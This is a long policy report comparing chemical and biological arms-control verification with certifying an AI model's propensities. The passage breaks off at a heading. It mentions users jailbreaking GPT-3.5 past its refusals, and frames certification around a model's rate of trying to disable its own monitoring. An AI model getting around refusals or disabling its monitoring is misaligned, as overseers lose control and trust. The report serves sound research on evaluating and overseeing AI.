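# What chemical and biological arms control implies for certifying an AI model's propensities

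## The two treaties and the idea of a propensity threshold

Nearly every state has given up chemical and biological weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Both treaties deal with dual-use materials, which have peaceful uses as well as uses in weapons. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. A laboratory that grows a dangerous bacterium may be working on a vaccine or on a weapon. Banning such materials outright would shut down a good deal of industry and medicine, so both treaties make the ban depend partly on the holder's purpose, which someone then has to determine.

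A similar difficulty has come up in AI regulation. Some AI models can already do dangerous things, and one proposal would require their developers to show that the models are unlikely to do them.

In this report, capability means what a state, facility or model can do, whether or not it does it. Intent means the purpose for which a state or person makes or holds something. A locksmith can open every front door on the street but normally intends to open only the customers' doors. Inspecting the locksmith's tools would not establish that intent, because a burglar might carry the same ones. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a rule, without needing to trust that party, so a neighbour who just asks the locksmith and believes the answer has not verified it.

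The corresponding term for AI models is propensity, meaning how strongly a model tends towards one kind of behaviour over others it can also produce. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, give the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. It usually refused requests for harmful content, but users obtained that content by "jailbreaking" it, or finding wording that got around the refusals. The model therefore had the capability already, and a propensity not to use it.

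### The treaties in outline

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the CWC and has 193 member states, according to its *About Us* page. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, adopted the treaty's text in September 1992. States could sign it from January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997 (OPCW, 2018). Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. By August 2025, states had declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 metric tonnes, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for students at a model United Nations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, describes how OPCW inspectors make routine visits, watch over the destruction of weapons and investigate alleged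 violations. Inspections do not guarantee compliance. Syria, for example, used chemical weapons and did not comply with the inspections, and it lost some of its rights under the treaty as a result.

The BWC is the older of the two treaties. States could sign it from 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither, according to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. Parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The text does not itself ban their use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited, and it permits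 biological defence programmes.

No organisation implements the BWC and no inspectors enforce it. A support unit in Geneva helps to run meetings and collects the parties' yearly reports. In 2022 the parties decided to enlarge the unit from three staff to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025). A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Council has never used its power to investigate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*.

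### How the threshold proposal came about

In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other institutions published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which split the testing of AI models into two questions. The first is how capable a model is of causing extreme harm, and the second is how far it has the propensity to do so. They called tests of propensity "alignment evaluations". As a rule of thumb, they proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues ends its makers did not want. Releasing such a model would then require very strong controls against misuse, and very strong assurance from alignment evaluations that the model will behave as intended. This scheme comes close to a propensity threshold, because a model judged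 dangerous for its capabilities can be released only if the evidence about its propensities is strong enough.

The phrase "propensity evaluation" seems to date from that October, when its earliest cited use appeared in a published dialogue, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*. The dialogue was about the documents in which AI companies set out when further scaling would be too dangerous without better protections. One participant distinguished two arguments that a company could make for the safety of a powerful model. The "control" argument is that the model could not do serious damage without getting caught, even if it tried, and the "propensities" argument is that it is unlikely to try. This participant was fairly hopeful about control for the first generation of very useful systems but much less so about propensities, saying that the technology was "very far from being able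 to confidently evaluate" them. If a determined search for inputs that make the model misbehave found nothing very suspicious, the participant would count that as "non-trivial evidence, though not amazing". The other participant was less hopeful about control and expected it to be much harder.

Sharkey and colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research gave "propensity" its working definition in November 2023 and recommended that audits cover propensities. The idea of a threshold appears in *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a post written by a small team in early 2024 and put online by Maxime Riché that August. The team wrote that if a model is capable of dangerous behaviour, its developer might have to use propensity evaluations to demonstrate that the model's propensity to act dangerously "is below a threshold".

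That is a single sentence in a long, openly unfinished text about terminology. It is immediately followed by the counter-argument that policymakers might prefer developers to show that the dangerous capabilities have been removed from the model or made inaccessible to anyone who could use them. Propensity evaluations would then matter less. Evidence that a capability is gone or inaccessible is quite different from evidence that a model has safe propensities. A government that destroys its nerve gas in front of inspectors does not have to persuade anyone of its good intentions, and a developer who could permanently remove a capability likewise would not have to prove that its model has no propensity to misuse it.

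The team also separates what a model does from its motives, and uses "propensity evaluation" to mean a test of only the former. Propensity therefore has the role in AI regulation that intent has in the treaties, though the two are not the same. A tester can count how often a model does something without deciding whether it has purposes, and can put one model through ten thousand situations, which no inspector can do with a government. The model may still behave differently outside the test.

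The vocabulary is still unsettled. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) complain that people use capability, propensity, value and similar terms interchangeably and confuse them all with observed performance. Researchers have begun measuring propensities, prompted in part by the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. But according to *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), the first set of scoring guides for one new statistical method covers a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about). A regulator worried about catastrophe would want rather different items. The battery adds further items from psychometric work.

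### What a certificate would have to state

"Below a threshold" is not yet a claim that anyone could check. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) gave an example of the kind of statement that a mature science of testing should be able to support: that a bad outcome is less likely than one in 10,000 "under normal use conditions". The same essay judged that the field was not there yet. Written out in full, a certificate might read as follows:

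> Version 3.1 of the model, running with the instructions and tools listed in the annex, tries to disable its own monitoring in fewer than one in 10,000 customer tasks. The tester is 95 per cent confident of this.

Each part of this would need debate. On the behaviour, for example, people could disagree about whether a model that deletes a log file while tidying a full disk counts as trying to disable its monitoring. Capability tests mostly avoid such questions because the model either solves the task or fails. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* points out that testing a propensity requires sorting behaviours into groups partly by judgement, which makes the boundaries harder for other testers to reproduce.

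To choose a threshold, a regulator needs to know how bad one occurrence would be and how widely the developer means to deploy the model. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, a limit of one attempt per 10,000 tasks allows 100 attempts a day. That might be tolerable for a minor lapse, but it would be absurd for the harms that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind, such as the loss of tens of thousands of lives.

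The deployment distribution, the mix of situations that the model meets in real use, also matters, and the phrase "normal use conditions" leaves much of it unspecified. It doesn't settle, for example, whether a user who spends an evening trying to provoke the model counts as normal. Certifying average behaviour is also different from certifying worst-case behaviour. Even small details can matter: Apollo Research cites work in which changes to a prompt's formatting moved the accuracy of language models by up to 76 percentage points. That result concerns capability, but it is a reason to be wary of a propensity measured with one style of prompt.

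At 95 per cent confidence, a model at or above the limit would pass the test by luck no more than one time in twenty. The figure does not cover the chance that the testers defined the wrong behaviour or picked unrepresentative situations, so a certificate that omitted the assumptions behind the test would look more reliable than it is. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that an artificial task is a fair stand-in for the real danger. It concludes that developers could not, at the time, justify many of these assumptions well.

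Finally, the certificate has to specify what it covers. Sharkey and colleagues prefer the term "AI system", which includes the model together with its standing instructions and any databases it draws on, because these change what it does. They also stress the system's affordances, meaning the tools, resources and opportunities to act that it is given. A model that behaved well without internet access might behave differently with it. Developers also keep training models after release, so the certificate must either lapse with every such change or list the changes after which it remains valid.

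### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

Calling a rule unverifiable can mean different things, one of which is that no evidence could ever settle whether the rule is being followed. No inspection today can establish whether a government will decide next year to turn a lawful stock of bacteria into weapons, because the decision does not exist yet. No finite number of tests can prove that a model's rate of some behaviour is exactly zero across every input it might receive. The sensible response to a rule that is unverifiable in this sense is to change it, for example by setting a threshold above zero. The impossibility of proving a rate of zero is probably the main reason to have a threshold at all.

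They may instead mean that present methods are inadequate. The remark in the 2023 dialogue about being "very far" from confident evaluation is an example. Research can improve methods, and Apollo Research compared the testing of AI models with early aviation, which went from pioneers trying to stay in the air to statistical safety standards within about half a century. The 2023 judgement may therefore no longer hold, although the complaint of Voudouris and colleagues suggests that even the basic concepts still needed work in 2026.

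In other cases, a verification method exists but the parties won't accept what it requires of them. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States turned down a proposed way of verifying the BWC over concerns about proprietary information. An AI company may object for similar reasons to letting outsiders examine a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy. The parties can negotiate over this kind of obstacle, and what they will accept can change. Wasil and colleagues expect states to tolerate more openness the more dangerous they believe AI to be.

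### False certification and false accusation

Even a workable verification method will sometimes give the wrong answer. False certification means passing a party or model that breaks the rule. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons as a party to the BWC until defectors exposed the programme. The treaty does not issue certificates of compliance, but the effect was much the same as a false certification.

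False accusation means judging that a party or model breaks the rule when it does not. Inspectors might mistake a vaccine plant for a weapons plant. A tester might mark a model down for snooping when it opened a file it needed for its task. The public bears most of the harm from a false certification, while a false accusation can keep a developer from selling a product that was very expensive to build. Apollo Research expected companies to contest such decisions in court.

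With the same evidence, a regulator can make wrong accusations rarer only by certifying more models that exceed the threshold, and vice versa. Suppose that 10 models out of 100 exceed the threshold, and that a test flags nine of those 10 along with one in ten of the 90 compliant models. The regulator then accuses 18 developers, nine of them wrongly, and still certifies one dangerous model. A stricter pass mark might catch that last model, but with more wrong accusations. The share of accusations that are wrong also depends on how common violations are. If only one model in 100 exceeded the threshold, the same test would on average flag 11 compliant models for every violator it caught.

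## How the Chemical Weapons Convention checks purpose through quantities

Under Article II of the CWC, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, and then only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The article defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Chlorine meets this definition, so even a single cylinder is a chemical weapon if an air force intends to drop it on a village.

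The treaty permits four groups of purposes. The broadest is industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful work. States may also hold toxic chemicals for protection, such as testing gas masks, and for military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as fuelling rockets. The fourth is law enforcement, "including domestic riot control", and states have argued for years about how much this category covers.

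The words about types and quantities give inspectors something to check, since they can identify a chemical and weigh it. A laboratory that claims to be testing gas masks needs very little nerve agent, so a tank holding two tonnes would discredit the claim. Finding only a few grams would not confirm it, because that amount is also consistent with planning an assassination.

The rule is this broad because a ban on named poisons would miss any that chemists discovered later. In February 2026, five European governments told the OPCW that, according to their investigations, someone had poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, with epibatidine. Epibatidine is a toxin from a South and Central American frog, and chemists have made it since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers. None of the treaty's lists includes it, but the OPCW's *Opening Statement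 by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) states that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity falls under Article II, whatever the chemical's origin. The same flask of epibatidine could therefore be lawful research material or a chemical weapon, depending on its intended use.

### Schedules and thresholds

The general purpose criterion covers far more chemicals than anyone could inspect, so the CWC has three schedules, which list chemicals that carry specific declaration and inspection duties. A chemical left off the schedules is still unlawful as a weapon, but routine inspectors are not looking for it. According to UK government guidance (2016), the schedules roughly reflect how much commercial use a chemical has and how relevant it is to chemical warfare.

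Schedule 1 contains chemicals such as sarin, which have a history as weapons and little or no other use. The *Chemical Weapons Convention* allows a state to hold at most one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most production must take place at a single small facility, in reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres each and on production lines that cannot run continuously. A state that wanted to make tonnes of nerve agent would need a visibly different plant. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare that production.

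Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but is also a raw material for mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Further rules cover plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. According to the UK guidance, this is because such plants have versatile equipment.

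For everything below Schedule 1, the duties depend on tonnage:

| Type of chemical | Site must declare above | Site is open to routine inspection above | Minimum notice | Normal maximum visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, starred | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
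| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The figures are annual amounts. For Schedule 2 they cover what a plant produces, processes or consumes, and for the other rows only what it produces. The BWC has no such thresholds.

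A declaration for a Schedule 2 site must include the owner, the location, the plant's main activities and its production capacity. It also lists how much of each chemical the site made, used, imported and exported in the past year, and how much it expects to make or use in the next. The state must also declare each chemical's purpose, including the types of product and whether the chemical goes to another company or abroad. Inspectors can then check the plant against this stated purpose.

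Schedule 3 declarations are much less precise. They give production only in ranges, one of which runs from 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes, so nobody could use them to look for a few missing tonnes.

### Routine inspections

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025: 130 at plants making unlisted chemicals, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 facilities and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. Most inspections were therefore at plants that qualified because of their equipment and output, even though they did not make any listed chemical on that scale. Some AI rules likewise impose duties based on what a model can do.

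At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors can follow the chemical through the plant, from the store where it arrives, along the feed lines to the reaction vessels, and on to storage and waste treatment. They look at records and take samples. The treaty gives them three particular aims: to check that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that its production and use match the declaration, and that nobody has diverted the Schedule 2 chemicals to a prohibited activity. At Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals, inspectors check the declaration and look for Schedule 1 chemicals, but the stated aims don't include checking for diversion.

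The inspection rules come closest to checking purpose at the few approved Schedule 1 facilities outside a state's main one. Inspectors there have to verify that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". For example, someone has to judge how much nerve agent a programme for testing protective suits requires. This is still a judgement about quantities, and a chemist can make it without guessing at a government's plans.

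The stated function of sampling is to check for undeclared *scheduled* chemicals. The analysis was not designed to find a new poison that is on no schedule, even if that poison is illegal under Article II.

The treaty also limits how often inspectors can come. For Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals combined, a country's yearly maximum is three inspections plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a limit of 20. A country with 100 such sites could receive at most eight. If the OPCW used the full allowance and chose eight different sites at random each year, a given site would have an 8 per cent chance of a visit in any one year and a 57 per cent chance of at least one in ten years.

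Companies worry that inspectors will take their trade secrets. The treaty therefore provides for managed access, in which inspectors and their hosts negotiate what the inspectors may see. Hosts can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers or limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. A state that withholds full access during a challenge inspection must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern by other means, and it may not use secrecy to hide a violation. Managed access works well when the question is narrow, such as whether sarin is present, because inspectors can answer it without learning a company's recipe for a pesticide. They could not investigate everything the company plans to do without learning such secrets.

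### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover sites that states have declared. For hidden sites, a member state can request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW examines a particular place in another member state. The Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours of receiving the request.

The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches its border. It must start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival, and must let the inspectors inside the requested boundary within 108 hours (four and a half days). Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and take air and soil samples around the edge. They may check departing lorries, subject to managed access, but not departing people or their private cars. These checks would make it hard to remove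 a production line unnoticed, but would not stop someone from carrying out a few grams of nerve agent in a pocket.

No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and the Director-General's account of the OPCW's work in March 2026 mentions none. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's first years but never requested a challenge inspection. In April 2018, an American-led coalition bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

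One plausible reason for this reluctance is the risk to the accuser. It has to name the site and set out the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect will appear to have been cleared.

### A hypothetical plant with 0.6 tonnes missing

Suppose that a factory uses thiodiglycol to make ink. Its records for the year show 12 tonnes arriving. Making the ink used up 10.9 tonnes, another 0.5 tonnes went out as waste, and the amount in storage was the same at the end of the year as at the start. The material balance is then:

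> 12 − 10.9 − 0.5 = 0.6 tonnes missing

Thiodiglycol is in part B of Schedule 2, so a plant using 12 tonnes a year is above the inspection threshold, and inspectors would want an explanation.

The plant's records and measurements do not account for 0.6 tonnes, but this gap doesn't prove that the chemical left the plant. Some may have stuck to the inside of the pipes or gone down a drain, or the supplier may have delivered less than it charged for. If the chemical did leave, an employee may have sold it to another ink maker for cash. Showing that it went to a weapons programme would take further evidence, such as a buyer with no use for ink or a delivery to an army base.

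How suspicious the gap should look also depends on how well the plant measures. Suppose that the figures for intake and product are each typically off by 1 per cent, and the waste figure, which is harder to measure, by 20 per cent. (A "typical" error here means one standard deviation.) If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

> √(0.12² + 0.11² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.19 tonnes

The missing 0.6 tonnes is about three times this typical error. If errors follow a bell curve, a plant that had neither diverted nor lost any of the chemical would show a gap this large only about once in 1,200 inspections. The gap therefore probably has a cause other than measurement error, though it may only be a leak.

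Now suppose the figures for intake and product are typically off by 3 per cent instead. The combined error rises to about 0.5 tonnes. Around one honest plant in nine would then show a gap of 0.6 tonnes or more by chance, so the same missing amount is now weak evidence against the plant.

Poor measurement also makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm only when a gap is so large that at most one honest plant in 20 would show it by chance. With the better instruments, they can set the alarm at 0.31 tonnes and will catch a real loss of 0.6 tonnes about 93 per cent of the time. With the worse ones, they have to set it at 0.82 tonnes and will catch the same loss only about a third of the time. The rate of false accusations is the same in both cases, but inspectors with the worse instruments will falsely certify a plant with that loss about ten times as often. The treaty's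 rules for Schedule 2 give no figure for an acceptable gap.

These sums assume that the errors are random. A delivery meter that always read 5 per cent too high would by itself produce most of the 0.6-tonne gap every year, even if the plant's operators were honest. Averaging ten years of records would reduce the random errors but not this one, so someone has to test the meter.

A perfect balance would not prove innocence either. A manager who stole 0.6 tonnes could record the waste as 1.1 tonnes, and the books would balance. To catch this, inspectors would have to measure the waste themselves or compare the factory's purchases with its supplier's sales. Comparisons between countries are unreliable, however, because the figures that importing and exporting states declare often don't match. The World Trade Organization notes that the treaty's members had no agreed understanding of "import"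 and "export". In 2008 they adopted a common definition for declarations to reduce discrepancies.

A site has to declare its use of thiodiglycol only if it uses more than one tonne. Whoever received the missing 0.6 tonnes could therefore process all of it at another site without having to declare it.

### Russia's declared stockpile

In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. In August 2020, a Novichok nearly killed Navalny. Britain held the Russian state responsible for the Salisbury attack, and Western governments blamed it for the attack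 on Navalny. Russia denied responsibility for both.

The 2017 confirmation was accurate as worded, because it covered only the stock Russia had declared. Destroying that stock could not show that the declaration was complete, so the confirmation did not establish that Russia had no chemical weapons left. People could misread the AI certificate imagined in the previous section in the same way, by taking a low rate of bad behaviour on customer tasks to describe everything the model might do.

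The thresholds would not have helped either, because poisoning one person takes a minute fraction of the 100 grams that a medical laboratory may make each year without declaring it. The Salisbury agent was not on any schedule in 2018. The members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 with effect from June 2020. The compound that OPCW laboratories identified in Navalny's samples that autumn resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. The general purpose criterion made it illegal to use either poison, but sampling for scheduled chemicals would have missed both.

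### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, shortly after rockets carrying sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. This completed the elimination of what Syria had declared. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) recounts that the Syrian government still used sarin against civilians in the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The chlorine attack on Douma came a year later.

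The inspectors never accepted the declaration as accurate and complete, so this was not a false certification. Since 2014 they have reported 26 issues with it, and by May 2026 they had closed only seven. The rest involve potentially large quantities of undeclared chemical agents and munitions.

In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to complete several measures, including declaring its remaining sarin and any chlorine that it did not intend for a permitted purpose. The wording follows from the general purpose criterion, but it was a strange demand to make of a suspect, because Syria could comply only by identifying the chlorine it meant to use as a weapon. Syria had completed none of the measures by the deadline, and in 2021 the members suspended several of its rights, including its vote.

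Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities began to cooperate with the OPCW. Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. Its teams had visited just over 20 locations by May 2026. The authorities also handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents, and former chemical weapons experts gave interviews.

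Cooperation did not always preserve the evidence. Some of these experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the authorities to leave them in place. When a team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said that someone had removed them in December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders.

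In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some were rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* quotes Fernando Arias, the OPCW's head at the time, as saying that the find confirmed the inspectors' repeated conclusion since 2014 that the old government had withheld information and tried to mislead them. Russia's delegate at the UN Security Council complained that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself".

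In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had verified as destroyed since 2014 (L'Orient Today, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*). The search was still going on in November, when *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported the discovery of what appeared to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect ever to have "a 100-percent accurate declaration".

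Syria regained its voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The original decision required Syria to first complete all the measures from 2020, and in late May the OPCW still counted none of them as complete. But in November 2025 the members had authorised the Executive Council to consider "any progress made" instead. They seem to have treated the new government's openness as evidence of its intent while the count of Syria's weapons was far from finished.

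The inspectors noticed the inconsistencies within about a year of Syria joining the convention. They did not find the weapons until 2026, because they needed a government willing to show them where to look.

### Drugs released as "law enforcement"

In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful opioids related to fentanyl into the building and then stormed it. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. The drugs were toxic chemicals under Article II, and the stated purpose was to free hostages from criminals. States disagreed for years about whether this kind of use counts as law enforcement.

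Article II does not define "law enforcement", but it defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals not listed in the Convention's schedules whose irritating or disabling effects disappear shortly after exposure ends. Police may use these agents, but the Convention bans them as a method of warfare, so whether the same canister is legal depends on how it is used. OPCW teams have confirmed the presence of CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine.

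The case for a broad reading starts from the word "including". If law enforcement includes riot control, it must cover more than riot control, so police may sometimes use other chemicals. A sleeping gas might also save hostages who would die in an ordinary assault.

Opponents reply that the types and quantities must still suit the purpose, and that these drugs do not. The gap between a dose that knocks someone out and one that kills is small, and nobody can control how much each person in a crowded hall breathes in. Opponents also fear that a state could develop such drugs, build devices to spread them and train people to use them under the heading of police work. That would undermine the treaty's check on quantities, because nobody can estimate how much sleeping gas a national police force needs in the way they can estimate how much nerve agent a mask-testing programme needs. A large stockpile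 would therefore no longer be good evidence against the stated purpose.

Inspection could not have settled the matter, because two states could agree on the identity and weight of every chemical in a police store and still disagree about whether the store was legal. In December 2021 the members voted, over Russian opposition, for an understanding that the aerosolised use of drugs acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. This understanding makes the method of release the test, whatever the police's motives, and witnesses and samples can help to establish that method.

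### The case for routine inspection

Defenders of the system can fairly object that these cases test it on something it was not built to do. The American Chemical Society (ACS) describes routine inspections as "cooperative events" at which teams verify the contents of declarations. They were designed to make it risky to divert chemicals from declared sites, not to determine a government's intentions or find a secret laboratory.

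The inspections make good sense as a deterrent because they can make weapons slower and more expensive to build, even if they never uncover one. A state that wanted to divert thiodiglycol from the ink factory would have to falsify the records of deliveries, production and waste consistently. It would also have to keep the staff quiet and clean the equipment well enough to pass a chemical analysis, with perhaps two days' notice of a visit. It might well build a secret plant instead, but this would need its own staff and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

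It is hard to tell how much routine inspections deter cheating, because a plant where nobody was tempted to cheat looks the same as one where the inspections deterred someone. The case for them also assumes that something else covers undeclared sites. The Convention provides for challenge inspections to do this, but states have been unwilling to use them, so in practice information about undeclared sites has come from intelligence agencies, defectors and, in Syria, a change of government.

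The deterrent also depends on inspections taking place. The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026, but in March its Director-General warned that rising travel costs, restrictions in several countries and worsening security might prevent it from completing them all.

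## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections

Much like the CWC, the BWC defines what it bans by purpose, but it has no inspectors to apply that rule. Article I forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include preventing disease and protecting people against attack. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The article lists no agents, so it covers newly designed viruses as well as anthrax.

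Like the CWC, the Biological Weapons Convention refers to types and quantities, which inspectors could try to measure. But the quantity of a biological agent is usually much weaker evidence of purpose than the quantity of a chemical.

### Why counting works badly in biology

At the ink factory, inspectors could compare what came in with what went out because thiodiglycol does not multiply. Bacteria do. A culture that doubles every half hour will double 20 times in ten hours:

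> 2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000

With enough food and space, a milligram of bacteria in the morning could grow to about a kilogram by the evening. Real cultures slow down as their food runs out, but an inspector who measured the amount in a freezer would still learn little about how much its owner could have next week. A state expecting an inspection could also destroy all but one vial of its stock and regrow the rest later. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, quote the arms control scholar Filippa Lentzos as writing that biology "defies material accountancy-type verification methodologies".

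Very large quantities would still be strong evidence of a weapons program, since no vaccine maker needs large stocks of dried anthrax. But a state has less reason to keep such stocks if it can grow the agent when it wants it. This problem is extreme for AI models, because a developer can copy a model's weights very quickly and the number of copies doesn't indicate how the model tends to behave.

Inspectors would learn little more from equipment. Vaccine makers grow microbes in tanks, separate them from the liquid and often freeze-dry the product, and a weapons programme might use the same machines. Revill and colleagues describe newer plants that use disposable tanks and can quickly switch to making something else. Even equipment for spreading an agent can have an innocent use, because farmers spray crops from drones.

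Telling defensive research from offensive research is even harder. A team testing a vaccine against inhaled plague has to expose animals to airborne plague, and its results would also interest an attacker. In September 2001, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live pathogens, to learn how it would work. American officials considered this defensive. Some arms control specialists thought it broke the treaty, because the ban on weapons makes no explicit exception for defensive research. The US government would probably have called the same object proof of a weapons programme if inspectors had found it in an Iraqi laboratory.

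In *The Focus and Function of BWC Verification* (Lele, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024), a collection of four experts' views, Matthew Shearer of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security writes that much of a weapons programme may look the same as legitimate research, and that the deciding factor is intent.

### The bargain of 1972

The governments that negotiated the BWC knew they could not verify it and chose a complete ban anyway. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies were less willing to give up. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, before there was any treaty. The Soviet Union, which had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory, accepted a separate biological treaty in 1971. The treaty left out inspections and let states complain to the Security Council instead.

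The bargain made some sense for the United States, which had already decided that it could do without these weapons. It gave up little by joining a treaty that others might break, and the treaty might still restrain some of them. But this reasoning assumed that biological weapons were of little military use and that few states would bother to cheat. The secret Soviet programme showed that at least one party thought the weapons were worth having.

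The ban may still have done much good. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from the treaty's meetings, credits it with a major role in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That judgement is hard to test, since states may also have avoided these weapons because they are difficult to control.

### The experts' study of 1991 to 1993

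Iraq's biological programme became an international concern during the Gulf War of 1991. Later that year, the BWC's parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The experts evaluated 21 measures and reported in September 1993. The measures included site visits and remote methods such as studying satellite images, trade figures or scientific journals. The experts thought reading journals would be cheap and unintrusive, and could help inspectors decide which sites to visit.

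They concluded that combinations of measures would help strengthen the Convention, but acknowledged that some of the technology had shortcomings. This was a fairly modest finding, because measures can strengthen a treaty without showing conclusively whether a particular state is complying with it.

Combining measures catches more cheating but also raises more false alarms. Suppose that each of three independent measures has a 30 per cent chance of raising an alarm about a cheating state. Together they have a 66 per cent chance of raising at least one. But if each also has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm about an innocent state, the three together will do so 14 per cent of the time. Following up the alarms requires a procedure as well as technology.

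### What the protocol would have done

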